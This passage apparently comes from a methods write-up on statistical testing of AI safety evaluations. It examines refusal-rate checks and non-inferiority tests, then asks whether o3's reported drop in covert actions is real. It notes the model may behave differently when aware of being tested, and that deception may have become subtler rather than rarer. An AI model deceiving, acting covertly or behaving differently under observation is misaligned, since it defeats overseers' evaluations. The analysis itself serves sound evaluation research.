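In a further experiment, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure at once in larger models, and a similar rule had the opposite result. This rule applied to needless refusals, which a judge rated from 1 to 10 over hundreds of conversations. Chen and colleagues rejected one version of a 72-billion-parameter model because its refusal rating had risen from 1.002 to 1.034, even though it had a better safety score than the eventual winner (42.8 against 38.7).

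One check rejected an increase of 0.03 on a ten-point scale, while the other passed models that had lost 12 percentage points, because both test whether a change is statistically detectable, not whether it is large enough to matter. A non-inferiority test, with the largest acceptable drop chosen beforehand, would avoid this. Under the assumptions above, a team would need about 600 prompts to show that a model's ability to follow instructions has dropped by less than 5 points, if the true drop is zero.

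### Training against deception

OpenAI's training of o3 reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. A comparison would need only about 60 cases per arm to detect an effect that large with 80% power, provided the cases are unrelated and each arm uses different ones.

Grader error is unlikely to explain the drop. If the real rate had stayed the same, the grader must have caught only about 3% as many covert actions after training as before. Variation between training runs is also an unlikely explanation, since the drop is more than six times the 2-point standard deviation assumed earlier.

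The comparison is weaker in how well its test cases represent actual use. The training also made o3 more aware of being tested, so the 0.4% may describe its behaviour in tests better than its behaviour in use.

The conversations that resemble ordinary use are more relevant, but measurement error could more easily explain their result, a fall in deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. If training made deception subtler and the grader became only 45% as likely to catch it, measurement error would account for the whole drop. If the grader became 70% as likely to catch it, the true rate after training would be about 20%, a real fall of 11 points.

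To help resolve this, people who can recognise the subtler cases could label 500 randomly chosen conversations from each arm. Their labels would be enough to measure a drop of this size to within about 5 points without the automated grader.
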